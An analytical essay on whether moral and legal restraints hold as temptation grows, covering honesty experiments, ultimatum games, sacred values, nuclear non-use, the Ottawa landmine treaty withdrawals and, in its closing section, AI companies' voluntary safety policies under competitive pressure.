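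In the two-player version of Kajackaite and Gneezy's game, a participant who claimed to have thought of the right number took the prize from another participant, who would otherwise have received it. Claims still rose with the prize, from 28% at $1 to 49% at $50, so harm to somebody else is not enough to make people more honest when the stakes are higher. The money in the wallet already belonged to a named person, while the other participant had no right to the prize before the game began, so taking the prize may not have felt like stealing.

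The low reporting rate for empty wallets probably reflects effort more than honesty. An employee who leaves one in a drawer gains only a few minutes. The employees were also at work, at a counter where a stranger had just asked for their help. As Scientific American noted, the study cannot show what passers-by do with wallets they find in the street.

Attempts to repeat the study have raised questions about its measure of honesty. FORRT's *Civic honesty around the globe*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication, from China in 2023, with a mixed outcome. Employees emailed owners about as rarely as in the original, but the researchers got back many more wallets than employees had reported. The original study would have counted people as dishonest if they kept a wallet safe until its owner came looking for it. *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting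 civic honesty needs to consider local norms* (Hung, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people's reasons for reporting wallets also differ somewhat there. The original study's comparisons between countries are therefore less secure than its findings on the effect of money within them.

### The price of punishing someone else

In the ultimatum game, responders who reject an unfair offer give up their own share to deny the proposer the rest. For a long time, experimenters found that raising the stakes hardly affected how often people did this. But proposers rarely make very low offers, so experimenters had few chances to see whether responders would turn down a small share of a very large sum.

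In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) designed an experiment in villages in north-east India that produced many low offers. The sum to divide ranged from 20 rupees to 20,000 (about 40 cents to $410), so rejecting a 10% offer cost a responder anywhere from 2 rupees to 2,000. As the sum grew, responders became less likely to reject the same percentage, and rejections approached zero.

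*Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* reports a milder version of this pattern from Indonesia, with stakes of up to three times the average participant's monthly spending. Responders accepted lower percentages when more money was at stake, but proposers offered about the same share as before. We can't tell whether the proposers were being fair or cautious, since a rejection would have cost them a lot of money too.

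Rejecting an unfair offer differs from refusing to act unfairly. A responder who accepts 2,000 rupees out of 20,000 has done nothing wrong, but has let the proposer get away with an unfair offer. It therefore seems that a large sum can easily outweigh the willingness to punish, even among people who would not make such an offer themselves. This matters for any restraint that relies on third parties to punish offenders, because they may have too much to lose by punishing just as the temptation to offend increases.

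### When an offer of money backfires

Some people say that no amount of money could persuade them to give up a particular thing, for example a homeland. Psychologists call such a thing a *sacred value*.

In 2007, Jeremy Ginges and colleagues published a study of Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. They first identified people who said that no benefit could justify a certain concession. Nearly half the settlers said this about giving up land, and most of the refugees said it about giving up the right to return to their families' lost homes. Participants then read about possible peace deals that included the concession. Some read a basic deal, others the same deal with a large payment added, and others a deal in which the opposing side also made a painful symbolic concession.

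Adding money to the deal made people without a sacred value less hostile, but it made those with one angrier and more supportive of violence. If everyone had a price, the payment should have made the deal more acceptable to them too, or at worst had no effect. They became less hostile when the other side gave up something sacred of its own, although this brought them no material benefit.

Morteza Dehghani and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2010 when they asked Iranians about their country's nuclear programme. Participants who treated the programme as sacred disapproved more of a deal to end it if the deal included money. The study extended the finding to a different country and a much newer issue, though it was not a direct replication. People had been attached to the land in the first study for generations, but the Iranian programme had become a national controversy only a few years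 earlier, so sacred values evidently don't need centuries to form.

A fixed amount of guilt can't explain this result, because if guilt were fixed, adding money could only make the deal more attractive. The money may instead change what accepting the deal means. A refugee who gives up the right of return for peace can see this as a sacrifice, but if he also takes a payment, he may feel he has sold the right. His guilt or shame would then increase with the payment, as it does for the employee with the wallet.

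The main weakness of these studies is that nobody had to turn down real money. Respondents lose nothing by saying in a survey that a homeland is beyond price, and people on one side of a negotiation have a reason to say it even if they might eventually settle. Their anger may still be sincere, and it can wreck a negotiation whether or not they would refuse real money.

### When a fine replaces guilt

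Charging people for doing wrong can also backfire. In 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described an experiment at ten day-care centres in Haifa, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, roughly $3, for arriving more than ten minutes late. Over the following weeks, the number of late parents at these centres about doubled. When the centres dropped the fine, lateness stayed at the higher level.

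A common explanation is that the fine displaced a moral motive. Suppose a parent feels guilt worth 15 shekels about keeping a teacher waiting. She will be late only if an extra quarter of an hour is worth more than that to her. If she treats the fine as the price of a service, she no longer feels guilty, and being late costs her only the 10-shekel fine. When the fine is removed, her guilt doesn't return, so being late costs her nothing.

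Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation that involves no guilt. Parents may not have known how the centre would respond if they were often late, and some may have feared that it would exclude their child. They learned from the small fine that the worst consequence was mild, and they still knew this after the fine was removed. Both explanations fit the lasting increase in lateness, so the experiment doesn't settle which is right. The exact size of the effect is also uncertain because only six centres charged the fine.

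The traffic-light experiments show that a small penalty doesn't always reduce obedience. Obedience was 61% with no penalty, almost the same (62%) with a 10% chance of losing everything, and 78% with a 90% chance. The penalty was a punishment for breaking a stated rule, and participants could hardly mistake it for the price of a service. A large enough fine should also work by making the act too expensive. If the centres had charged 100 shekels, few parents would have been late, even if they no longer felt guilty about it.

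Money seems to have opposite effects in the Haifa daycare case and in the peace negotiations. The parents accepted that they could pay to be late, but people with sacred values rejected the idea that money could compensate them for their land. Collecting a child on time is ordinary consideration, and many parents may have been glad to pay a small bill instead of making an awkward apology. A payment may therefore weaken a mild conviction and strengthen opposition from people with an absolute one, so its average effect would depend on how many people hold each kind.

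### How many people have a price

Kajackaite and Gneezy's game, in which lies could not be detected, gives the most direct estimate of how much money it takes to get different people to lie. Among those who could gain by lying, about 18% lied for $1, so $1 was enough to outweigh any conviction they had against it. About 39% lied for $50. If the two groups were alike, roughly a fifth of people would lie for $50 but not for $1, and about 60% would either need more than $50 or not lie at any price.

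That 60% is an upper limit on how many had an absolute conviction in this setting, and the true figure may be far lower. When Kajackaite and Gneezy asked a seminar audience of more than 100 people, all but one said they would lie if the benefit were large enough. Their answers were hypothetical, like a survey respondent's refusal to sell a homeland, but they are believable for a harmless lie about a die. The experiment with people playing chief executives also shows how little money it can take to get people to lie when the lie is legal and looks like part of the job.

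Most people would therefore probably give up everyday honesty for some sum, which ranges from almost nothing to more than experimenters can usually afford to offer. Absolute convictions seem more common where people's identity is involved, as it was for nearly half the settlers, though the evidence for them comes from what people said. The wallet results complicate measurement, because experimenters usually find somebody's price by raising the offer, and this fails if a larger sum makes taking it feel worse.

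The fifth to a quarter of people who would wait at the red light whatever others did would not necessarily demand the most money to jump it. Waiting cost them only about 50 cents, and some of them might have jumped the light for $20. Some of the people who waited only because others did might have turned down the $20 as long as everybody else was still waiting.

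## Restraint among states when the stakes change

Most of the people who lied about a die roll or waited at a red light decided alone, about small sums of their own money. A state decides through a president, a cabinet and a military staff, and it can't feel guilty. We need to know what it would mean for a state to have a conviction before asking whether states hold back because of one.

### How a state can internalize a norm

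A state may refrain from an act because its leaders think it is wrong or because, whatever their own view, they fear a public that thinks so. It may also refrain because earlier leaders built the restraint into its organizations, so that acting otherwise takes time and effort. Only the leaders' own belief is a conviction in the sense used for persons.

President Harry Truman seems to have acquired a moral conviction against using nuclear weapons after ordering the atomic bombings of Japan. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) reports that he stopped further atomic attacks the day after Nagasaki and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was "too horrible". He later refused to hand the bombs over to the military because he thought they were weapons for wiping out women and children. During the Korean War he recoiled from using them again. Yet he also began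 an immense build-up of the American nuclear arsenal, so his conviction did not extend to owning the weapons.

A leader who fears public opinion has to consider it abroad as well as at home. According to NSC-68, an influential American policy document from 1950 quoted in Schwartz (2024), Americans "would probably rally in support" of a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but more people abroad, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that such a war was just. An American president might therefore have had more to fear from allies than from voters.

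Organizations restrain leaders mainly by changing what leaders can easily do. In 1946, Truman put atomic bombs under a civilian agency and reserved the authority to use them for the president. From 1962, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara built up conventional forces in Europe so that NATO could fight without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, but it too spent heavily on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs. Schelling calls this an unacknowledged form of arms control, since the aircraft would have been useless in a war that was bound to become nuclear.

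These kinds of restraint respond differently when payoffs change. Suppose using a nuclear weapon would be worth 5 to each of three presidents. The first would feel guilt worth −6. The second would feel no guilt but expects a public backlash worth −6. The third expects neither, but has conventional forces that would achieve the same result. All three hold back. If a long war turns the public in favour of nuclear use and the backlash shrinks to −2, the second president uses the weapon. If the enemy digs in too deeply for conventional bombs to reach, the third uses it too. The first still holds back, but her successor may not share her conviction.

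Tannenwald uses "internalized" more broadly. She expects leaders to come to believe in the prohibition and governments to build it into their institutions, until states take it for granted when they define their interests. This broader meaning suits a history of how the prohibition grew, but to predict what happens when temptation rises, it helps to distinguish leaders' beliefs from government institutions.

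### A convention, a tradition or a taboo

Schelling points out that "conventional" can mean ordinary, but can also describe something that arises as if by agreement. Nuclear weapons are unconventional in both senses. By the end of the 1950s, the United States could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. The inhibition against using nuclear weapons still applied to these, though some military planners thought it shouldn't. States settled on a line between nuclear weapons and all others, rather than between large and small bombs or, as President Eisenhower suggested in 1955, between military and civilian targets. The nuclear line is easy to see and leaves little room for argument about where the next step would stop.

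Other limits in war have worked the same way. During the Korean War, the United States didn't bomb airbases in China, on the understanding that Chinese air attacks came from North Korea. Chinese pilots who took off in Manchuria touched down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets, which kept them within the rule.

Nuclear non-use differs from Sunday closing because, in most of the cases Schelling discusses, the state that might have been attacked had no nuclear weapons and so could not offer nuclear restraint in return. The convention has to hold among the states that own the weapons or may own them later. A state that used one would have less reason to expect the others not to. In a 1964 speech, President Johnson referred to "19 peril-filled years" without nuclear use, and Schelling reads him as treating those years as an investment that a single use could destroy.

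On this reading, a state would use a nuclear weapon once the gain exceeds the value it places on other states' restraint. Schelling thinks such use might repeat the horror of Hiroshima and strengthen the inhibition, or might show that the weapons are effective and make them acceptable. A quick success with few civilian deaths would presumably weaken the convention more than a catastrophe would.

The political scientists T. V. Paul and Scott Sagan prefer to call the non-use of nuclear weapons a *tradition*. In their view, states have become used to treating these weapons as different, and leaders expect a state that breaks the habit to damage its reputation and set a dangerous precedent. A modest military advantage would not justify those consequences. But a government facing conquest would have little reason to protect its reputation for later decades, so the tradition should fail first among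 states in that position.

Tannenwald uses *taboo* to mean a belief about the non-use of nuclear weapons, rather than the non-use itself. People who hold this belief see the weapons as forbidden and dangerous, and expect terrible consequences if anybody uses them. A leader who fully shared it would not weigh the gains from use against the costs, so a larger gain should not change the leader's decision.

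| | Why a state holds back | If use became more advantageous | If another state used a nuclear weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Convention** | It expects other nuclear states to | It uses one when the gain exceeds the value of their restraint | It loses its main reason to hold back |
| **Tradition** | It expects to pay in reputation and precedent | It uses one if it is desperate enough | It has less to lose, but still something |
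| **Taboo** | Its leaders think use is wrong | It holds back without weighing the gain | It holds back |

Scholars disagree about how strict the taboo has to be. The political scientist Harald Müller argues that a taboo allows no exceptions by definition. Others compare it with the prohibition on killing people, which most of us hold very firmly but suspend in cases of self-defense. Similarly, the World Court found in 1996 that using nuclear weapons was generally unlawful, but said that it could not reach a definite conclusion about a state whose survival was at stake. Tannenwald writes that the taboo is not yet "a fully robust prohibition" and that it makes nuclear use less likely. Her position therefore allows for a very strong conviction that would give way if the stakes were high enough, as well as an absolute one.

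She also objects that a focal point can't explain where the line came from, because somebody had to draw it. In 1945 people could have seen the atomic bomb as a larger version of the bombs that had already burned Tokyo, or as closer to poison gas, which had gone unused on the battlefields of Europe. American officials worried about the second comparison and tried to play down reports of radiation sickness. In 1948 a United Nations commission grouped atomic weapons with chemical and biological ones as "weapons of mass destruction". Two years later a petition to ban the bomb, which communist organizers had begun partly to weaken the United States, quickly gathered 500 million signatures. The American government resisted much of this, so the line did not simply reflect the interests of the strongest state.

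Her history is good evidence of how the line began, but it doesn't settle what keeps states from crossing it now. A line drawn by protesters could survive because governments find it useful, just as the bakers' habit could outlast any memory of the wedding that started it. Tannenwald also allows for change in the other direction. One of her four routes to the taboo starts with non-use for any reason, even a shortage of bombs. Repetition turns non-use into a convention, and the convention becomes an obligation, much as pressing the same button for nine rounds seems to have created one among Guala and Mittone's students. The three readings may therefore describe different periods, or different leaders in the same period.

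A taboo also makes punishment harder. The obvious response to a nuclear attack is a nuclear reprisal, which might restore the fear of retaliation but would also break the taboo again. The boat owner whose guilt kept him from retaliating faced a similar problem. States that wanted to preserve the taboo would have to punish the attacker by other means, and a state tempted to attack might doubt that those would hurt enough.

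### Korea in 1953

When Eisenhower took office in January 1953, the Korean War had reached a stalemate. North Korea and China had no nuclear weapons, and the Soviet arsenal was far smaller than the American one. Several people in the new administration found the idea of using the bomb attractive. The minutes of a National Security Council meeting on February 11 record Eisenhower suggesting the area around Kaesong, near the front, as a good target for tactical atomic weapons. At the same meeting, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles spoke of the moral inhibition on using the bomb and said the government should "break down this false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. The administration used no nuclear weapons, and the two sides signed an armistice in July.

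Tannenwald reads the episode as evidence of an emerging taboo. Some officials believed that atomic weapons could stop the Chinese, but Eisenhower worried about how people at home and abroad would react. The best evidence for her reading is that Dulles was still saying in October 1953 that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo", which suggests that it was getting in his way.

The same minutes also allow a more prudential reading. In May the Council accepted in principle that a wider war might involve nuclear weapons, and Eisenhower said his great anxiety was that the Soviet air force might attack Japan's almost defenceless cities. Retaliation would therefore probably have fallen on an ally rather than the United States, but that risk was still a reason for restraint. The armistice came before Eisenhower had to decide, and Schelling regards it as a matter of speculation whether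 he would have used the bomb if the fighting had gone on for many more months.

Schelling also doubts that anybody was protecting a convention in the first year of the war. In December 1950, after Chinese armies had entered the fighting, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to urge Truman not to use the bomb. But Schelling does not recall the American government or public caring much about preserving the chance of a tradition of non-use. Little tradition existed yet, because only five years had passed since Nagasaki.

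The record fits a social norm better than a conviction, at least for Eisenhower and Dulles. They worried about other people's disapproval and the danger to Japan, but did not think nuclear use was wrong in itself. Truman's private horror seems closer to conviction, though neither he nor Eisenhower used the bomb in Korea.

Tannenwald offers the 1991 Gulf War as a less complicated case. A small nuclear weapon would have been useful against Iraqi troops in the desert, few civilians would have died, and Iraq could not have replied in kind. Schelling drew a different lesson, writing that "we were spared from temptation" because Iraq did not use its chemical weapons against American troops. He thought that if it had, with devastating results, the president would have faced strong pressure to respond with nuclear weapons. They disagree about the payoffs. The American-led forces won quickly without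 nuclear weapons, so using one would have added little, and the decision not to use one is therefore weak evidence of a taboo.

Schelling was more impressed by the Soviet war in Afghanistan, where a nuclear power accepted a costly and humiliating defeat. He never heard or read any public discussion of whether it might use nuclear weapons there. A taboo could explain that silence, but it could also be that bombs designed for cities and armies were of little use against scattered guerrillas.

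### Raising the payoff in surveys

Researchers have described hypothetical wars to members of the public and varied how much a nuclear strike would achieve, because historians can't rerun the Korean War with a stronger incentive to use nuclear weapons.

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published the first well-known experiment of this kind, *Atomic Aversion*, in 2013. Americans read that al-Qaeda was working on a nuclear weapon at a remote site in Syria, and that the United States could destroy the site with conventional or nuclear weapons. The expected number of Syrian civilian deaths was the same either way. When both kinds of strike had a 90% chance of success, about 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike had only a 45% chance, just over half did.

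If these answers had reflected an absolute taboo, the second figure would have been no higher than the first. Roughly a third of the public seems to have had an aversion that a large enough military advantage could outweigh. Opponents mostly feared that an American strike would set a precedent and lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. People who object for that reason are defending a convention or a tradition, even if they give the same answer as people who think nuclear use is wrong.

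*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017) raised the number of deaths in a hypothetical war. Respondents read a mock news article in which the United States had imposed severe sanctions on Iran for violating a nuclear agreement, and Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 people, the same number as died at Pearl Harbor. According to War on the Rocks, the war had since killed more than 10,000 Americans, and the president could either invade, which would kill another 20,000 Americans, or launch a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to force a surrender. Some respondents read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports the results.

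| | Strike kills 100,000 | Strike kills 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| **Preferred the nuclear strike to an invasion** | 55.6% | 47.7% |
| **Would support the president if he ordered it** | Just over 59% | Just over 59% |

The first strike would kill 5 Iranian civilians for each American soldier it might save, and the second would kill 100. This twentyfold increase reduced the share who preferred the strike by about 8 percentage points but hardly changed the share who would support it. Sagan called the support for killing 2 million people the study's "most shocking finding" (Stanford University, 2017). Support was higher among Republicans, older people and those who approved of the death penalty for murder.

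In the scenario where a nuclear strike killed 2 million people, at least one respondent in ten would not have chosen the strike but would have backed a president who did. A president who fears the public's reaction and waits for a majority to demand a strike would therefore underestimate the support they would have after ordering one.

Older polls seemed to show that Americans were growing more averse to using nuclear weapons. About 85% approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and approval later fell. Sagan and Valentino doubt that we can infer much from these polls about attitudes toward nuclear weapons in general, because Japan is now a close ally and the hatreds of the war have faded. Someone may regret what happened to Hiroshima and still support a nuclear strike on a current enemy.

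Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, reran a key question from the Iran study and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They found that Americans believe strongly that targeting civilians is wrong, and argued that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life. People who knew about the Geneva Conventions were less likely to approve. According to UMass Amherst, people asked to think about law and ethics before answering were also less likely to approve. The two pairs of researchers later debated the results in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*

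The rerun shows that a few questions can remind people of a norm that a mock news story about dead Americans may make them overlook. But a norm that affects people's answers mainly when they are reminded of it is a weak safeguard in a war, unless someone in the room reminds the decision-makers. The rerun is also more relevant to the norm against killing civilians than to the norm against using nuclear weapons. Someone could oppose destroying a city with any weapon and still accept a nuclear strike on troops in a desert.

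Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco found a stronger aversion in Russia. In their scenario, Russia was at war with NATO, and respondents would not support even a demonstrative nuclear explosion over an unpopulated area. Nobody would have died in the explosion, so concern for civilians can't explain their refusal, which looks more like a taboo on the weapon itself. But the Russians may also have feared nuclear retaliation, since NATO has nuclear weapons, while al-Qaeda and Iran had none in the American scenarios. The two results would be easier to compare if Russians had also read about an enemy that could not retaliate.

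More recent experiments suggest that much of the opposition to nuclear use weakens when enough is at stake. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a study of nearly 3,000 Americans, finds that people who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the expected number of American military deaths rose. Sagan, Valentino and Janina Dill found broadly similar attitudes among the British, French and Israeli publics. In all of these countries, people preferred conventional weapons when they worked equally well, and support for a nuclear strike fell as it killed more civilians.

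These studies measure what the public says about a hypothetical war rather than what leaders do in a real one, and respondents don't have to give the order or face allies afterward. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* also notes that attitudes shift with the arguments people meet in the press, and they would meet many more in a real crisis. Evidence about officials is scarcer. Reid Pauly studied American wargames held between 1958 and 1972, in which officials and experts played out crises, and found that participants worried about retaliation and about being seen as warmongers.

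But the surveys weaken one explanation of non-use, which is that leaders hold back only because they believe their own citizens would never forgive them. If that were right, many American presidents would have misjudged their citizens. This is possible, since the Oregon landlords also misjudged one another, but restraint that rests on such a mistake could fail quickly once leaders read the polls.

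### Smaller and more accurate weapons

Goddard and Larkin think that this line of research asks too simple a question. Researchers treat the non-use of nuclear weapons as the result of either rational calculation or moral norms, and design surveys to see which matters more. Goddard and Larkin argue that each category contains mechanisms that can lead to opposite predictions when the technology changes. Their example is the new generation of accurate nuclear weapons with low yields, meaning that they release less energy when they explode.

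A Minuteman III missile carries a 300-kiloton warhead, some 20 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and about half of these missiles would land within 120 to 200 metres of their targets. The B61-12 bomb can be set to yield as little as 0.3 kilotons and may be accurate to within five metres. By one estimate, an American attack on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people with Minuteman missiles, and perhaps as few as 700 with low-yield, accurate weapons.

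For rational restraint, the surveys combine the harm retaliation would do with its credibility, which is how likely the attacker thinks it is. Suppose a state would gain 5 from a strike and lose 1,000 if the other side retaliated with large weapons. Even a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter the state, because its expected loss is 10. If both sides have switched to small weapons and retaliation would do only 100 in harm, a 1% chance means an expected loss of 1, and the state strikes. But a government may be much more willing to retaliate with a small weapon than to start a war that ends in its own destruction. If the chance of retaliation rises to 20%, the expected loss is 20, and the state holds back again. With small weapons, then, the state in this example strikes if the chance of retaliation is below 5% and holds back if it is above.

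American strategists have made both arguments. In a 2017 interview, General James Cartwright, who once commanded the country's nuclear forces, asked whether precision made the weapons more usable and answered, "It could be." Defense officials have replied that only a limited nuclear option can deter a limited nuclear attack, since nobody would believe a threat to answer one small bomb with hundreds of large ones.

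On the moral side, the drop from 3 million deaths to 700 could win over leaders who objected only to killing civilians. Goddard and Larkin warn that such leaders would be misjudging the weapons. A low-yield bomb dropped on a city would still kill a great many people, and the spread of fire and radiation is hard to predict.

They add a mechanism, *contestation*, that the surveys leave out almost entirely. People argue about what a norm requires, and a change in technology gives them something new to argue about. Campaigners for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states supported, describe the weapons as inherently inhumane and indiscriminate. An advocate of accurate weapons can reply that the new ones are neither, and that anybody who cares about civilians should welcome them. When American Catholic bishops condemned nuclear deterrence in the 1980s for relying on mass slaughter,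 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter answered that this was a moral reason to build more precise weapons.

The defence of drone strikes shows how such an argument can succeed. Once drones let a government kill a suspected terrorist at little risk to its own forces, defenders of the practice could describe it as "targeted killing" in self-defence, and the older norm against assassination became much weaker. It weakened because they persuaded others that a different rule applied, not just because there was more to gain from breaking it.

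Contestation is useful for describing how norms change, but poor for predicting whether restraint will last. Goddard and Larkin say the outcome depends on who builds the larger coalition, and they don't predict who will. Because their account fits both continued restraint and its collapse, it is hard to test until the outcome is known.

The neutron bomb is a precedent for proposals to build more usable nuclear weapons. It was designed to kill people by radiation with comparatively little damage from blast and heat. Schelling recalls that in the early 1960s, and again during the Carter administration, opponents objected to it because it would be tempting to use. They feared it would blur the line between nuclear and other weapons and open the way to larger nuclear weapons. In the 1970s, American arms controllers and energy analysts also dismissed a plan to generate clean electricity by exploding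 tiny nuclear bombs underground. As far as Schelling could tell, they thought even nuclear explosions with a good purpose were bad and should stay that way.

These people tried to keep the temptation from growing rather than rely on the restraint to withstand a greater one. That makes the long record of non-use harder to interpret, since the nuclear states may have kept to the rule partly because they avoided building the weapons they would have been most tempted to use.

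### Leaving the landmine ban

The nuclear rule has never faced a clear test of this kind, but the ban on anti-personnel landmines recently did. In 1997 more than 120 states signed a treaty in Ottawa that bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these mines, which go on killing civilians for decades after a war. Russia, China and the United States never joined. Finland joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines.

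Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made anti-personnel mines more valuable to Russia's neighbours by raising the danger of an attack and showing how effectively minefields could slow an army. On March 18, 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Treaty, which bans these mines. Finland's government announced on April 1 that it would prepare to do the same. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a state notifies the United Nations.

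| | Notified the United Nations | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania** | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| **Finland** | July 10, 2025 | January 10, 2026 |
| **Poland** | August 20, 2025 | February 20, 2026 |

The four ministers said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom to choose how to defend the alliance's eastern flank. They also promised to keep protecting civilians as the laws of war require. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said there was no immediate threat to his country but that it had to prepare for a more dangerous future. The Finnish parliament approved the withdrawal by 157 votes to 18.

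Ukraine's president signed a decree on leaving the treaty in June 2025, and the next month the government told the United Nations that it was suspending its obligations. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and a state that is at war when its six-month withdrawal period ends remains bound until the war is over. The drafters evidently foresaw that states would most want to leave when they were fighting. The rule had little practical effect, since the United States had agreed in November 2024 to supply Ukraine with anti-personnel mines.

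Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, regretted Finland's decision to leave and argued that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma on mines and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use them.

A self-enforcing convention explains these events poorly. Finland and the Baltic states gave up their mines while Russia kept its own, so their restraint did not depend on expecting Russia to do the same. They also did not start to leave the treaty because other members had begun using mines against them. Their expectations of Russia did change, but they came to expect an invasion, which made mines more useful whether or not Russia used any.

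A social norm fits better. The governments took care to justify leaving to their allies and their own citizens, as people do when they accept that others are entitled to an explanation. They also left together, so no single state had to bear all the disapproval. Families in China did something similar when they promised one another to stop binding their daughters' feet. But states that face the same threat at the same time would act at about the same time anyway, so the timing is only weak evidence that they wanted to leave as a group.

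The withdrawals are about equally consistent with a conviction that can be outweighed. The governments said that the danger they faced now outweighed the harm mines do to civilians, and none said it had been wrong about that harm. Estonia's defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, said in March 2025 that his country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use the mines. Estonia therefore gave up the rule to have the option later, which a state with an absolute objection would not have wanted.

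To tell whether these governments were following a social norm or acting on a conviction that a large enough threat could outweigh, we would have to know what they would have done if the threat had grown but all their neighbours had stayed in the treaty. Norway is the closest case, since it stayed while Finland left. Its officials may hold the stronger conviction, and the final text of the treaty was negotiated in Oslo. But Norway also has less to gain from mines, since its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and Finland's is about 1,300, so we can't tell whether conviction or the smaller payoff kept it in.

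The states that left broke no promise, because the treaty included a procedure for withdrawal. Nuclear states have no such procedure for ending non-use, since they never signed an agreement establishing it. Schelling thought this might be an advantage, writing that "tacit conventions are sometimes harder to destroy than explicit ones" because they exist in people's minds and not on paper. In 1953 Eisenhower's government approved a document declaring nuclear weapons to be as available for use as other munitions, but did not use them.

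## What this implies for limits on AI

Most limits on AI development are written down, but by the companies that follow them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop some of the most capable AI models, have each published rules about the safeguards that a dangerous model needs. A state that leaves the landmine treaty has to wait six months, but Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) only requires the company to publish a change by the day it takes effect.

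No experiment has varied how much an AI company gains by crossing such a limit, so predictions about what these companies would do are inferences from game theory, laboratory games and the history of weapons.

### Which payoffs could move

The gain from crossing a limit first is probably growing. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that models complete half the time, based on how many hours the tasks take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If one company stopped for six weeks while a rival continued at that pace, the rival's models could handle tasks about 30% longer by the end. The figure would be 14% if progress were half as fast, so a company that pauses falls further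 behind when the field is moving faster. Epoch AI, a research group, also found a clear acceleration, but warned that it may be weaker on tasks whose answers are harder to check than those in programming and mathematics.

AI may also speed up the research that produces better AI, which would widen an early lead. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at roughly the point where AI doubles the rate of progress. In the policy's example, a year of normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in the scale of training, and a year at the doubled rate to an 81-fold increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models, although it did not think its newest released model had met it. Companies act on the payoffs they expect, so the expectation alone can increase the temptation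 to break a limit.

A company may also come to expect more harm from crossing a limit, and this can strengthen restraint. Suppose two companies face the bakers' payoffs, except that crossing the limit does harm that both of them suffer, whichever one crosses. Let h be the harm to each. If the first crossing does all the damage, a company gets 4 when both hold back, −h when only its rival crosses, 3 − h when it crosses alone and 2 − h when both cross. The required confidence is then

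2 / (3 + h).

If a second crossing does as much damage as the first, each company gets 2 − 2h when both cross, and the required confidence is

(2 − h) / 3.

| Harm from a crossing (h) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A second crossing adds no harm** | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| **A second crossing adds as much harm as the first** | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

If a second crossing adds as much harm as the first, an h of 2 is enough to make a company hold back, whatever it expects its rival to do. But if the second crossing adds no harm, a company that is certain its rival will cross does best to cross too, however great the harm from the first.

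Once one company has crossed a limit, how much risk a second company adds by crossing it depends on the danger. If one company has already released a model that helps people make biological weapons, another such model may add little risk. But if the danger is that companies lose control of their models, each company adds its own chance of disaster. If two companies each run an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 19%.

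In both cases, a self-interested company counts only the harm to itself. If crossing a limit would cause 1 unit of harm to the company and 100 to everyone else, the company would ignore the 100 unless it had a moral motive or a law made it pay for that harm.

The chance of detection matters when restraint depends on retaliation. Suppose a boat owner can fish in the bay secretly. Each season the other owner has a probability x of finding out, after which both fish every year. The cheat gains T − R each season until then and loses R − P each season afterwards. Staying out is at least as good when

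(1 − δ)(T − R) ≤ δx(R − P),

which gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / ((T − R) + x(R − P)).

| Chance of detection each season (x) | 100% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimum discount factor when T is 5** | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| **Minimum discount factor when T is 9** | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

An owner with a discount factor of 0.7 stays out when T is 5 and the chance of detection is 50%. When T is 9, even certain detection would not keep him out.

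Limits on AI may be hard to monitor. Anthropic writes that its threshold for AI-driven research "has proven difficult to operationalize", and a rival would find it harder still to tell from outside whether a company had passed it. If a breach might also give one company a lasting lead, the threat of later retaliation would be an even weaker deterrent, as it was when one boat owner might drive the other out of business.

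### Rules that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI announced a clause in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it guards against severe harm from its models. Under the clause, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

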